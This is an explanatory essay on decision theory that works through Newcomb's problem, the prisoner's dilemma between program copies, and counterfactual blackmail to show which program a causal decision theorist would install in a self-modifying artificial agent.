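# What a causal decision theorist would program into an artificial agent

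## Newcomb's problem and the difference between choosing an act and choosing a program

Causal decision theory (CDT) holds that an agent should choose the option with the best expected causal effects, treating as fixed whatever the choice cannot influence. Its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), ranks each option by how good the news would be that the agent had chosen it. Philosophers mostly test the two theories by asking what a person should do at the moment of choice. But someone who accepts CDT can also use it to decide what program an artificial agent should run, and the best program by that standard, nicknamed son-of-CDT, sometimes makes choices that CDT rejects. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether this counts for or against CDT.

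CDT and EDT agree in most decisions. Studying for an exam makes a student more likely to pass and is also good evidence that she will. The theories differ when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. Evidence of that kind is common. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some reason to expect heads on the next toss, though the first toss does not affect the second.

### Newcomb's problem

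The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case in which the theories conflict, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a clear one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice, putting the million in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing and leaving it empty if the forecast was two-boxing. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) gives the predictor a record of 99% correct forecasts, and the calculations below use that figure. The agent knows all of this. She cares only about money, so a dollar can stand for a unit of utility, the measure of how much she values an outcome.

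| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

To apply CDT here one needs an exact way of holding fixed what the choice cannot influence. David Lewis offered one in *Causal Decision Theory* (1981). He starts from what he calls dependency hypotheses. Each is a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. She does not know which of these hypotheses is true, so she spreads her credence (her degree of belief, summing to one) over them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives his definition of the expected utility of an act A as

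EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(K & A),

where the sum runs over the dependency hypotheses K, P(K) is the agent's credence in K, and U(K & A) is the utility of doing A if K is true. The part that makes the theory causal is P(K). It is her credence in K as it stands, and not her credence in K on the supposition that she does A. Every option therefore gets the same weights.

Only two hypotheses deserve any credence once the predictor has left. On one, the opaque box holds a million whichever option the agent takes. On the other, it holds nothing whichever option she takes. One can describe a third, on which the box would hold a million if she took one box and nothing if she took both, but that would give her a power over the contents which she knows she lacks. So let q be her credence that the box is full. Then:

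- One box: q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $0 = $1,000,000q
- Both boxes: q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = $1,000,000q + $1,000

Taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever the value of q. If she is nearly sure that the box is empty (q = 0.01), taking only that box is worth $10,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. If she is nearly sure that it is full (q = 0.99), the values are $990,000 and $991,000.

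The same verdict follows from the table without any probabilities. In each column the lower entry is $1,000 more than the upper one, so two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing, meaning that it is better in either case. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this argument with a friend who helped to fill the boxes, knows what is in the opaque one, and has agreed to signal which option would leave you richer. She will signal "both" whether the box is full or empty. Since you know her advice before she gives it, it is hard to see why you should need to wait for the signal, or even need the friend.

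A follower of EDT instead weights each outcome by her credence in it *conditional on the act*. Given that she takes only the opaque box, she is 99% confident that the predictor foresaw this and filled it, and given that she takes both boxes, she is 99% confident that the opaque one is empty.

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

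So an evidential decision theorist takes one box, which she prefers by a wide margin. If an agent fully expects to take both boxes, her probability q that the opaque box contains the million is about 0.01, and taking both is worth $11,000 on either theory. The theories disagree about the value of taking one box, the option she expects to reject. A causal decision theorist puts it at $10,000, because the opaque box is probably empty and would still be empty if she left the clear one behind. An evidential decision theorist puts it at $990,000, because leaving the clear box behind would be strong evidence that the million is there.

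EDT and CDT disagree even if the predictor is much less reliable than this. With these sums, taking one box is better according to EDT whenever her reliability exceeds 50.05%, while taking both is better according to CDT however reliable she is.

Both camps expect one-boxers to leave with about a million dollars and two-boxers with about a thousand. Defenders of two-boxing usually reply that the one-boxers had better options and did not make the most of them. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but that changing seats does not make anyone rich. Philosophers have argued over this for more than fifty years without settling it. Defenders of two-boxing do accept, though, that what the agent finds in the box depends on what sort of chooser the predictor took her to be, and she may have been able to influence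 that earlier.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma between copies

Computer programs can face a more ordinary problem that has the same structure as Newcomb's but doesn't need a predictor with a 99% record. Two copies of one program, which cannot communicate, must each either cooperate or defect. In each cell of the table, the first number is the agent's payoff and the second is its copy's.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
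|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma with players who think alike and know it. Let c be the agent's credence that its copy will cooperate. By the causal formula, cooperating is worth 2c, and defecting is worth 3c + (1 − c), which is 2c + 1. Defecting is therefore worth one unit more whatever c is. As with q earlier, the value of c makes no difference because the agent has no contact with its copy, so its choice cannot alter what the copy does. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets 1, although each would have received 2 if both had cooperated.

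An agent that follows EDT cooperates. If it is certain that the copy will make the same choice, it expects a payoff of 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects.

In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) argued that the two puzzles are the same. The payoffs above fit his argument. Defecting adds one unit to the agent's own payoff whatever the copy does, just as taking the clear box adds $1,000 whatever the predictor forecast. The copy's cooperation adds two units, just as the predictor's favorable forecast adds $1,000,000. In both cases, the agent's choice has no causal effect on the larger sum. Lewis thought the other details were inessential. The forecast can be made before, during or after the agent's choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it. Nobody even has to make a forecast, as long as some process takes place that *could* support one. The best such process is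 to run a replica of the agent in a replica of its situation, and Lewis allowed that the replica might be a pattern of bits in a computer. He concluded that it is rational to defect in the prisoners' dilemma, however alike the two players are and however certain they are of deciding alike.

Yudkowsky and Soares find that consequence unacceptable. They propose a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or someone predicts it. An FDT agent cooperates with its copy and takes one box.

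Cases like these may matter more for machines than for people. In the Oxford thesis *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett observes that an artificial agent is far more likely than a human to exist alongside copies that use the same decision procedure, and to have source code that others can inspect and perhaps exploit.

### Choosing an act and choosing a program

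So far the question has been what an agent should do once it is standing in front of the boxes or sitting in its separate room. A different question is what program to give an agent that *may* face such a situation later. The first is a choice between acts, taking one box or two, and the second is a choice between programs. The two are easy to confuse, especially when the agent is a machine and "what should it do?" sounds like a request for a specification. A *causal designer* uses CDT to choose the program an agent will run, and the choice takes effect at *installation*, when that program begins to govern the agent. The designer may be an engineer, or the agent itself if it can rewrite its own code.

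Which puzzles are relevant also depends on the question. Barnett notes that if one is asking which theory to program into an AI, one can fairly dismiss a puzzle because no AI would ever face it. That objection doesn't apply when one is asking which theory describes ideal rationality, because such a theory should give the right answer even in far-fetched cases. A designer can reasonably care about Newcomb's problem in proportion to the chance that the agent will face something like it.

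Causal decision theorists can accept this distinction, and some have applied it to people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they can grant that a person who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor would do well to cultivate a disposition to one-box, since the disposition will prompt a favorable prediction, but still hold that the act of one-boxing is irrational when the time comes.

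Two notions help in stating the second question. The first is *binding*, which means fixing one's own later act irrevocably, so that no decision remains when the time comes. A firm intention is not binding, because the agent can reconsider it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a CDT agent who receives two offers to be bound. One would commit her to taking one box, and would take effect before the predictor makes the forecast. The other would commit her to giving up smoking, in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. She accepts the first offer because it raises her chance of finding the million. She turns down the second because it would deprive her of a pleasure and do nothing about the lesion. Her reasons are causal in both cases. Some defenders of CDT blame the theory's poor results on agents' inability to bind themselves.

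The second notion is a *policy*, a complete rule stating what an agent does for each thing it might observe. In the standard Newcomb's problem, the agent sees nothing relevant before it chooses, so a policy amounts to "take one" or "take both". If both boxes are transparent, the agent can see whether the predictor's box is full or empty, and there are four policies. The agent might take one box whatever it sees, take both whatever it sees, take one if the box is full and both if it is empty, or take both if the box is full and one if it is empty. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, points out that nobody could correctly predict an agent with the last policy, since either prediction would lead it to do the opposite. He also uses a broader notion, the "comprehensive strategy", which assigns an act to every decision problem an agent could face, where a problem includes the agent's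 credences and utilities as well as its available acts.

A program settles a policy, but it can do so in more than one way. It may instruct the agent to take one box, which binds the agent. Or it may give the agent a decision rule, such as CDT, to apply when the boxes appear. The designer's options include both kinds of program.

Meacham quotes a remark Brian Skyrms made in 1982, that the question of what method to use for a series of decision problems is itself a decision problem. A sufficiently general theory of rational choice should therefore apply to the designer's choice among programs. CDT applies without modification. The act A becomes "install program X", and the dependency hypotheses describe how what the designer cares about depends on installation. The weights P(K) are still the same for every option, but different hypotheses may deserve credence. The agent in front of the boxes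 gave no credence to the idea that the contents depended on her choice. But a designer who installs the program on Monday, knowing that the predictor will study it on Tuesday and fill the box on Wednesday, has good reason to think that the contents depend on hers. She can judge a program by its likely effects, as the student judges an evening of study, and those effects may include a prediction.

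## The program that causal reasoning selects

The program the designer should install depends on when the predictor makes its forecast. If she installs the program on Monday, her choice can affect a forecast based on reading the agent's code on Tuesday, but not one completed on Sunday. She may not know which kind of predictor the agent will meet, so she needs a program that does well with both.

### Ranking the programs

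Take the Tuesday predictor, and compare a program that takes only the opaque box with one that takes both. (An agent left running CDT will take both, so leaving CDT in place counts as installing a two-boxing program.) The contents of the box might depend on the designer's choice in four ways. If the predictor is right 99% of the time about each program, and its mistakes about one have nothing to do with its mistakes about the other, her credences are these:

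| How the opaque box depends on the program | Credence | Payoff of one-boxing program | Payoff of two-boxing program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full if she installs one-boxing, empty if two-boxing | 0.9801 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Full whichever she installs | 0.0099 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Empty whichever she installs | 0.0099 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Empty if she installs one-boxing, full if two-boxing | 0.0001 | $0 | $1,001,000 |

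Multiplying each payoff by its credence and adding the results gives $990,000 for the one-boxing program and $11,000 for the two-boxing program. Treating the mistakes as independent only makes the table easy to fill in, since any credences on which the predictor is 99% reliable about each program give the same totals.

EDT assigned the same figures to the two acts, but the designer has not used EDT. Her credence in each row is the same whichever program she is evaluating, as Lewis's formula requires. She gives the hypothesis in the top row 98% credence, whereas an agent standing in front of the boxes gives it none. The dominance argument for two-boxing also fails because the one-boxing program is better by $999,000 in that row.

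The two camps agree on all of this. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that a person who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so.

With the Sunday predictor, the box is already full or empty by Monday, and nothing the designer installs will change that. Whatever her credence q that it is full, the two-boxing program is worth $1,000 more than the one-boxing program, just as taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more to a CDT agent facing them.

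It makes no difference whether the Sunday predictor foresaw what she would install. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an article on a website of explanatory essays, illustrates this with a CDT agent that gains the power to rewrite its own code at 7am. The agent will want its later self to take one box if the predictor scans it at 8am, but both boxes if the predictor scanned it at 6am. The predictor is equally well informed in both cases, because at 6am it can work out how the agent will rewrite itself an hour later. But the rewriting can causally affect only what the predictor learns from the 8am scan.

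A causal designer doesn't choose programs for the news they give her about the box. Her choice can therefore seem perverse, because a predictor as good as the Sunday one would have foreseen a simple one-boxing program and filled the box, so installing that program would be good news. But if she chose programs on that basis, she would not object to one-boxing on Friday, when the agent reaches the boxes.

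Suppose she thinks the agent is equally likely to meet either predictor, and that the agent will be able to tell which one it has met. She expects the Sunday predictor to have predicted two-boxing, so q is 0.01. Three programs are worth comparing.

| Program | If examined Tuesday | If examined Sunday | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | $990,000 | $10,000 | $500,000 |
| Always take both boxes | $11,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |
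| One box if examined after t, both if examined before | $990,000 | $11,000 | $500,500 |

The program in the bottom row is the best of the three for any value of q and any odds between the two predictors, as long as neither is certain. It one-boxes if installing it can influence the prediction and two-boxes if not, and the line between these two cases is called the *cut-off*.

Adding the one-boxing clause to a program that always takes both boxes raises its average payoff by $489,500, while adding the two-boxing clause to a program that always takes one box raises it by only $500. So a designer who found exceptions hard to write might settle for an agent that always takes one box. If the agent could not tell when the predictor had examined it, the designer would have it take one box unless the chance of a later examination was below about 0.1%.

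### What the derivation assumes

The designer and the agent have to want the same things. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagine an AI playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own programmers, who can predict its choice with 90% accuracy. If the programmers had chosen its program for their own profit, they would have made it cooperate and then defected against it. CDT would have recommended this to the programmers, but the AI would not have chosen that program for itself.

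Installing the program must also cost less than it gains. With the Tuesday predictor, the two programs differ by $979,000, so even an expensive installation can be worthwhile. Arbital describes a CDT agent that cannot rewrite itself and instead pays an assistant to stand nearby and threaten to shoot it unless it leaves the $1,000 behind. Before the prediction, this would be well worth $100, or even $100,000. But if the same agent unexpectedly gets the chance to pay the assistant $100 to leave after the prediction, it will do so, even if it believes that the predictor foresaw this and left the box empty, because without the threat it can take the $1,000.

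So the program has to be binding. An agent that one-boxes by default but consults CDT about whether to keep doing so will consult it in front of the boxes, and a good predictor will foresee this. Schwarz describes a person who has bound herself as having turned her future self into an automaton. This is strange to contemplate for a person but an ordinary specification for software, although if the software can edit itself, the designer must make the specification cover those edits too.

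The last assumption concerns what the predictor rewards. Arbital describes a character named Upsilon, who fills the opaque box only for agents that choose by picking the alphabetically first option. An agent that takes one box for any other reason finds it empty. If the designer expected her agent to meet Upsilon often enough, she would install the alphabetical rule instead of the two-clause program. Newcomb's predictor, by contrast, fills the box for any agent that will take one box, whatever its reasoning. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) calls problems of this kind "decision-determined", meaning roughly that the payoff depends on what the agent decides, or would decide, and not on how it reaches that decision. The derivation covers only those problems. We shouldn't expect it to cover more, since for any program one can imagine someone who rewards agents for not using it.

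### Copying, with a chance to change before and after

The same pattern appears without any predictor. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that runs CDT, can rewrite itself, and goes through four steps:

1. The agent has a chance to change its program.
2. Someone copies the agent.
3. The agent and its copy each have a chance to change their programs.
4. The two play a single Prisoner's Dilemma against each other.

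The payoffs are those of the earlier table, and the agent cares only about its own.

At step 1 the agent is a causal designer choosing its own program. If it leaves CDT in place, the copy will also run CDT, both will defect, and the agent will get 1. If it installs a program that cooperates, the copy will inherit that program, both will cooperate, and the agent will get 2. The copy's behavior is an effect of what the agent installs, just as the Tuesday forecast was an effect of what the designer installed on Monday, so by CDT's own standard the agent should replace CDT with the cooperating program.

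Suppose the agent misses this chance and reaches step 3 still running CDT. It can still install a program that cooperates, but the copy now exists separately, so rewriting itself will not change the copy. As in the game itself, cooperating yields one unit less than defecting whatever the copy does, so the agent declines to install the program. The copy makes the same calculation and also declines, and each gets 1.

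Between step 1 and step 3 the agent learns nothing surprising, and its preferences, its opponent and the stakes remain the same. Soares and Fallenstein explain the reversal by distinguishing an agent's preferences from its "optimization target", which combines the preferences with a way of working out what would happen if the agent acted differently. On a causal account, installing cooperation at step 1 would make the copy cooperate too, but installing it at step 3 would not. The agent's optimization target therefore changes even though its preferences don't, and at step 1 the agent has reason to prevent that change.

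Soares and Fallenstein regard the refusal at step 3 as a mistake. But they agree that an engineer who could alter only one of the two agents after the copying should make it defect, because the other would carry on as before. They object to treating the agent's own decision at step 3 in the same way, because the copy is running the same program on the same information and is bound to reach the same result. A defender of CDT replies that the copy's decision, however predictable, is still not an effect of the agent's. This is the same disagreement as in Newcomb's problem, applied to rewriting a program instead of taking a box.

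The program the agent installs at step 1 has to govern step 3 as well as step 4. If the agent installed an instruction to cooperate in the game but still used CDT to decide about rewriting itself, then at step 3 it would replace the instruction with "defect", its copy would do the same, and both would defect. Cooperation is the best instruction only if the program cannot detect whether it is running in the original or the copy. If it could, the agent would do better to install "defect if you are the original, cooperate if you are the copy", which would earn it 3. A causal designer installs cooperation here only because the available programs make both players act the same way, and mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection.

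The match need not be perfect. Soares and Fallenstein think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent who will make the same choice as you 90% of the time. With these payoffs, cooperating then yields an average of 1.8 (0.9 × 2), and defecting yields 1.2 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3). A causal designer will accept the same calculation if her choice of program causes the resemblance, as when she expects someone to make an imperfect copy of the program next week.

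### Soares and Fallenstein's general rule

The program the agent installs at step 1 is an instance of a general recommendation by Soares and Fallenstein. They say a CDT agent that can rewrite itself at time t should become an agent that will "forevermore" do what would have been best by a causal counterfactual constructed at t. A causal counterfactual is an account of what would happen if the agent acted in a certain way. Soares and Fallenstein build theirs on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's method for diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate an option, one cuts the arrows leading into the point that represents the choice, sets that point to the option, and follows the consequences along the arrows leading out. Everything those consequences don't reach stays as it was.

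For a designer, the point to set is the installation at t. In Lewis's notation, she scores each policy π by

EU(π) = Σ P(K) × U(K & install π),

where P(K) is her credence *at t* in the dependency hypothesis K. She installs the policy with the highest score. From then on, when the agent observes something, it looks up what that policy prescribes for the observation and does it. It does not draw up a new list of what its present act can and cannot influence.

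Written this way, the rule implies both clauses without stating either. The Tuesday forecast depends on π under nearly all the hypotheses the designer takes seriously, so the formula counts the million in favor of a one-boxing policy. The Sunday forecast is a fixed part of every K, so the choice of π cannot change it and the rule needs no special provision for it.

The agent can still learn. Its policy may include "if the forecast is for rain, take an umbrella", which lets it use the weather report as well as any other agent could. The best policy usually prescribes, for each observation, the act that CDT would recommend after that observation. Soares and Fallenstein point out that choosing a whole policy usually leads to the same behavior as choosing each act in light of what one has observed. The two methods lead to different behavior when the observation itself depends on the policy.

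### A blackmailer who reads the program

In the Newcomb cases above, the agent saw nothing informative before choosing, so it was hard to tell a rule about policies from a rule about acts. Soares and Fallenstein show the difference with a problem they call Counterfactual Blackmail.

An artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher gets hold of its source code and can therefore predict its behavior perfectly. The researcher has also written a virus that would crash the market and cost the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for 24 hours, and the agent can stop it only by wiring the researcher $100 million in that time. The researcher is honest but very risk-averse, and will release the virus only if quite sure that the agent will pay.

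Once the message arrives with proof that the virus is out, a CDT agent compares a loss of $100 million with a loss of $150 million and pays. The message arrives because the researcher has read the agent's code and knows it will pay.

The designer at t, before the researcher has the code, compares two policies:

- If the agent will pay on receiving such a message, the researcher releases the virus and the agent loses $100 million.
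- If the agent will refuse, the researcher keeps the virus in the drawer and the agent loses nothing.

The causal decision theorist programs the agent to refuse to pay. CDT recommends this at t because the code she writes will causally affect the researcher's decision. Soares and Fallenstein say that a causal decision theorist who has received the message should pay, but should build agents that don't.

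An agent that chose one act at a time could not get this result, because once the message comes, refusing is $50 million worse than paying. A designer who sets the agent's policy in advance does better by programming it to refuse, since that policy prevents the message from coming.

Programming the agent to refuse costs the designer nothing if the researcher predicts perfectly. If the researcher sometimes misreads the code, the agent will occasionally be blackmailed, refuse, and lose the $150 million. Suppose that the researcher always blackmails an agent that would pay, and blackmails an agent that would refuse with probability e. The expected value of refusing is then −$150 million × e, compared with −$100 million for paying, so refusing is the better policy as long as e is below two-thirds.

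The rule sometimes favors paying rather than holding out. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, which Arbital retells, an agent is dying of thirst in the desert when a selfish driver who is very good at detecting lies offers to take it to town for $1,000, payable on arrival. The agent values its life at $1,000,000. Once in town, a CDT agent would keep the money, because paying would bring it nothing. The driver can tell, and leaves it in the desert. If the driver reads the agent correctly, a policy of paying is worth $999,000 and a policy of not paying is worth nothing, so a designer who expected her agent to meet such a driver after t would have it pay.

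This holds only if the researcher's forecast rests on code copied after t. If the code was copied before t, an agent following the same rule gives in. Soares and Fallenstein use a variant of this case, which they call Retro Blackmail, to argue against CDT.

### What the program does when it writes programs

Suppose that on Friday the agent, now running the two-clause program, builds a successor. The successor's cut-off is still noon on Monday, even though its own code is written on Friday. Arbital's short companion article *Son of CDT* describes the moment the CDT agent first wrote the code as having "magical significance" for every later descendant.

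This is because the agent on Friday ranks possible successors by the counterfactuals drawn up on Monday. Suppose a predictor scanned the agent on Wednesday and will use the scan to forecast the successor's choice. Judged from Monday, that forecast depends on the program installed on Monday, including what it prescribes about building successors, so the successor should take one box. If the agent had still been running CDT on Friday, it would have treated Wednesday's scan as fixed and built a successor that took both boxes.

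A decision rule is *self-recommending* if it ranks itself among the best rules to adopt. CDT is not self-recommending for an agent that expects to meet predictors or copies of itself. The program that CDT selects is self-recommending, at least in the problems considered here, because any successor with a later cut-off would do worse by the standard that the program already applies. An agent that starts with CDT will therefore change its program once, as soon as it can, and then keep the new one.

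### From a blog post to a nickname

The idea developed mostly outside academic philosophy. In a January 2008 blog post, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky started from the point that even causal decision theorists would commit themselves to one-boxing if they could do so before the predictor examined them. He concluded that anyone who builds an AI that two-boxes should expect it to rewrite itself to one-box, provided it considers in advance that it might face the problem. An agent that can edit its own source code has "a cheap method of precommitment".

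Two years later Yudkowsky generalized the claim in *Timeless Decision Theory*, which sets out a forerunner of FDT that gives the same advice about Newcomb's problem and about copies. He argued that a causal decision-maker, given the option, would choose to imitate a timeless one on a large class of problems, because binding itself before the predictor examines it causes the box to be full. He did not claim that the agent would adopt timeless decision theory outright, since it might prefer some third algorithm. He acknowledged that he had no formal framework in which an agent could rank algorithms.

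Soares and Fallenstein described that third algorithm in 2014. As a general rule, they said, such an agent would do well in every Newcomb-like problem that began after t but continue to do badly in those that began before. Yudkowsky and Soares later summarized this by saying that a CDT agent should give up CDT for future dilemmas and keep it for any already under way. They credited the observation to a 2008 paper by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius as well as to Soares and Fallenstein.

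The nickname "Son-of-CDT" came from the same circle. Arbital reports that "logical decision theorists", meaning supporters of FDT and its relatives, use it for whatever algorithm a CDT agent rewrites itself into. According to Arbital, they generally think this algorithm would be logical decision theory for correlations formed after 7am and CDT for correlations formed before. That description is a conjecture about what the agent would choose, but writers who use the name often don't distinguish it from the name's definition.

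Most of this literature is informal. It consists mainly of a blog post, two reports from one institute, some articles on a website (the longer of which is described there as a draft), and much discussion in online forums. The informality does little harm in the simple cases, because once someone has specified what causes what, and when, the calculations for Newcomb's problem, the copies and the blackmailer are short enough to check by hand. The general rule is less secure, because Soares and Fallenstein state it in prose and support it with examples, but don't prove that it picks out the best program for every problem an agent might meet. The rule also assumes a causal diagram in which the agent's choice appears as a single point. They concede that it is not obvious how to construct one, because an accurate enough description would show the choice arising from a collection of transistors.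 They say it seems possible to draw a boundary around the choice, but warn that this may become quite difficult when an agent is spread over several machines.

The two descriptions of the program are also not clearly equivalent. Soares and Fallenstein's version needs only ordinary causation, because it judges a policy only by the effects of installing it. Arbital's summary refers to logical decision theory, which requires an account of what would follow if a computation had a different output, and Soares and Fallenstein say that no satisfactory account exists. The two versions agree about a copy made on Tuesday. But suppose that on Tuesday a second laboratory, which has never heard of the first, happens to write the same program. The correlation between the two agents arises after t, so on a literal reading of Arbital's summary they should cooperate. Under Soares and Fallenstein's rule, however,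 the designer's agent should defect, because nothing she did on Monday influenced the second laboratory.

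## Which predictions count as made before installation

The second laboratory wrote its program on Tuesday, a day after the designer installed hers, and her agent still defects against it. So something can happen after installation and still count as "before" the cut-off. The usual descriptions of the program obscure this because they refer to time, as in Soares and Fallenstein's distinction between problems that began before t and those that began after it. The derivation depends instead on what the choice of program can influence, and dates matter only because causes come before their effects.

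In Arbital's example, an agent rewrites itself at 7am, and a predictor makes a forecast at 9am based on a scan of the agent from either 6am or 8am. The forecast comes after the rewriting in both cases, but it counts as made after the rewriting only if it is based on the 8am scan.

Let f₁ be the designer's credence that the opaque box would be full if she installed a one-boxing program, and f₂ her credence that it would be full if she installed a two-boxing program. The difference f₁ − f₂ measures how much her choice of program influences the box's contents. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000f₁ and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000f₂ + $1,000, so one-boxing is better whenever f₁ − f₂ is greater than 0.001. For the Tuesday predictor, the difference is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. For the Sunday predictor, both credences equal q, so the difference is zero.

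The same test determines whether a causal agent should pay to bind itself. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) describes an agent that can pay $300,000 to sign a contract requiring it to pay $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The contract makes two-boxing unprofitable, so an agent that signs will take one box. A causal agent signs only if it can do so before the prediction. With a 99% accurate predictor, signing before the prediction raises its expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, a gain well above the $300,000 fee. Signing afterward would cost it the fee and the $1,000 it would leave behind by taking one box.

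A later event can also be too far away for the rewriting to affect. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay *Can you control the past?* (2021), Vladimir Nesov says that an agent following CDT doesn't care about anything outside its future light cone, the region that a signal sent now could reach without exceeding the speed of light. Some events inside the light cone are also unaffected by the rewriting, such as a forecast made next door at 9am from the 6am scan.

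A designer who installs a program before it is copied influences all the copies, however far apart they are when they choose. In Carlsmith's main example, the authorities copy a deterministic AI, place the two copies too far apart for either to signal the other in time, and give them identical inputs. Each copy can send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself. A designer who installed the program before the copying should have both copies send the million.

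### Old code and old genes

A predictor that read the agent's code before Monday may have worked out exactly which program the agent would install. Its prediction still counts as made before installation, like the Sunday predictor's, and Arbital's short article confirms that the new program takes both boxes in this case.

In Retro Blackmail, a researcher acquires an agent's original source code, and the agent then gets a chance to rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release a virus. That decision comes after installation, but it depends on how an imagined instance of the original code would behave. Soares and Fallenstein point out that on a causal account this instance is disconnected from the agent itself. The new program therefore pays the researcher.

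The date on which someone obtains the code doesn't matter either. Suppose a researcher steals a backup on Friday containing the code that the agent ran on the Saturday before Monday's installation. The theft comes after the installation, but the contents of the backup don't depend on it. The designer could have influenced the researcher by deleting the backup on Monday, but deleting it is a different act from choosing what the new program does when someone reads the old one.

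A predictor can also use an agent's old code either to establish what the agent used to be or to forecast what it will do now. In *is causal decision theory plus self modification enough*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor imagines a predictor who fills the box according to whether the agent was a one-boxer a year ago. An agent that knows it was a two-boxer then, and has since rewritten itself, can expect an empty box whatever it does now, so its present choice is not evidence about the contents. Another predictor might read the same year-old code to work out what the agent will do today, which would make the choice excellent evidence. A follower of EDT would take both boxes from the first predictor and one box from the second. A causal designer would have the agent take both boxes in either case, because she cannot influence either forecast.

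Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider a predictor who examines the agent's DNA at birth. In an appendix, they also let the predictor use the state of the universe at that moment. Once the agent has been born, committing to one box can't change the prediction, so CDT recommends committing to both, while EDT still recommends taking one.

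A predictor could use an agent's genes to foresee which program someone will install decades later only if the genes help determine the installer's choice. If the agent rewrites itself, its genes (or, for a machine, its first version) might shape the reasoning that leads to the new program. If an outside engineer does the rewriting, the predictor would learn little from the agent's genes alone and would need to know about the engineer too. The state of the whole universe would include whatever led to the engineer's choice.

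In a milder version from the forum discussion, the predictor relies on psychological tests that the agent took in childhood. One contributor says that the agent should then take both boxes. Another replies that if people regularly beat the predictor by reasoning this way, it could not be 90% accurate. That is correct, but it doesn't show that the causal designer is mistaken, because she doesn't expect to beat the predictor. She expects it to have foreseen the two-boxing program and left the box empty, and she would rather her agent had $1,000 than nothing.

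### The moment from which one plans

Philosophers often call a policy *ex ante* optimal if the agent would have wanted to commit to it at some earlier time. Cooper and colleagues show in their appendix that, for a causal planner, which policy is optimal in this sense depends on *which* earlier time is used. In the genes case, a planner at any moment after birth should commit to two-boxing. But a planner before birth who could set the agent's genes should choose ones that lead to one-boxing, because changing the genes would change the forecast.

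The table applies this to the predictors above, on the assumption that each planner knows which predictor the agent will meet and can bind the agent from the moment of planning onward.

| Moment of planning | Forecast from genes at birth | Forecast from code copied on Sunday | Forecast from code copied on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before birth, with power over the genes | One box | One box | One box |
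| Saturday | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Monday | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
| Wednesday | Both boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes |

All four planners use CDT, want the same things and know the same facts about the predictor. They disagree only because each can influence a different set of forecasts. Nesov similarly says that self-modification stops CDT from losing its concern for more of the world but does not restore the concern it has already lost. An agent that waits from Saturday to Monday to install the program can't recover the million it would have received from a predictor that made its forecast on Sunday.

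The top row applies only to a planner who can control whatever the predictor will read. In the genes case, a planner who lived before the agent's birth but could only leave instructions for its later life would be no better placed than the planner on Saturday. The engineers who write a machine's first version have a power that the machine itself never has. Soares and Fallenstein find that CDT treats the Retro Blackmail researcher's forecast as fixed at any moment from the agent's inception onward. The engineers act before then and determine the original source code, so if they use CDT and expect such a researcher, they should write an agent that refuses to pay.

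Cooper and colleagues' paper is mainly about agents that may be inside a predictor's simulation. In the body of the paper, they use an evidential standard, so they don't have to choose a moment. They note that this standard matches the causal one if the planner acts early enough that everything correlated with the agent's policy is also an effect of that policy.

### Predictors who read both versions, and agents that nobody copied

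A predictor might read the old code on Sunday and the new code on Tuesday. If it fills and seals the box on Sunday, the second reading changes nothing and the forecast counts as made before installation. If it discards Sunday's forecast whenever the two readings conflict, the forecast counts as made after installation. This is true even though a good predictor will seldom find a conflict, because f₁ − f₂ compares what would happen under each program. If the designer had installed the other program, Tuesday's reading would have changed the forecast.

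In an intermediate arrangement, the predictor might fill the box only if both readings indicate one-boxing. Suppose the designer is 99% sure that Sunday's reading indicated two-boxing. Tuesday's reading can then affect the contents of the box only in the remaining 1% of cases. If Tuesday's reading is 99% accurate, f₁ − f₂ is 0.01 × 0.98, or 0.0098. Installing one-boxing therefore adds $9,800 to the expected contents of the box at a cost of $1,000, so she should still install it. Once she notices that she is going to do so, she has reason to think that Sunday's reading indicated one-boxing, which increases f₁ − f₂.

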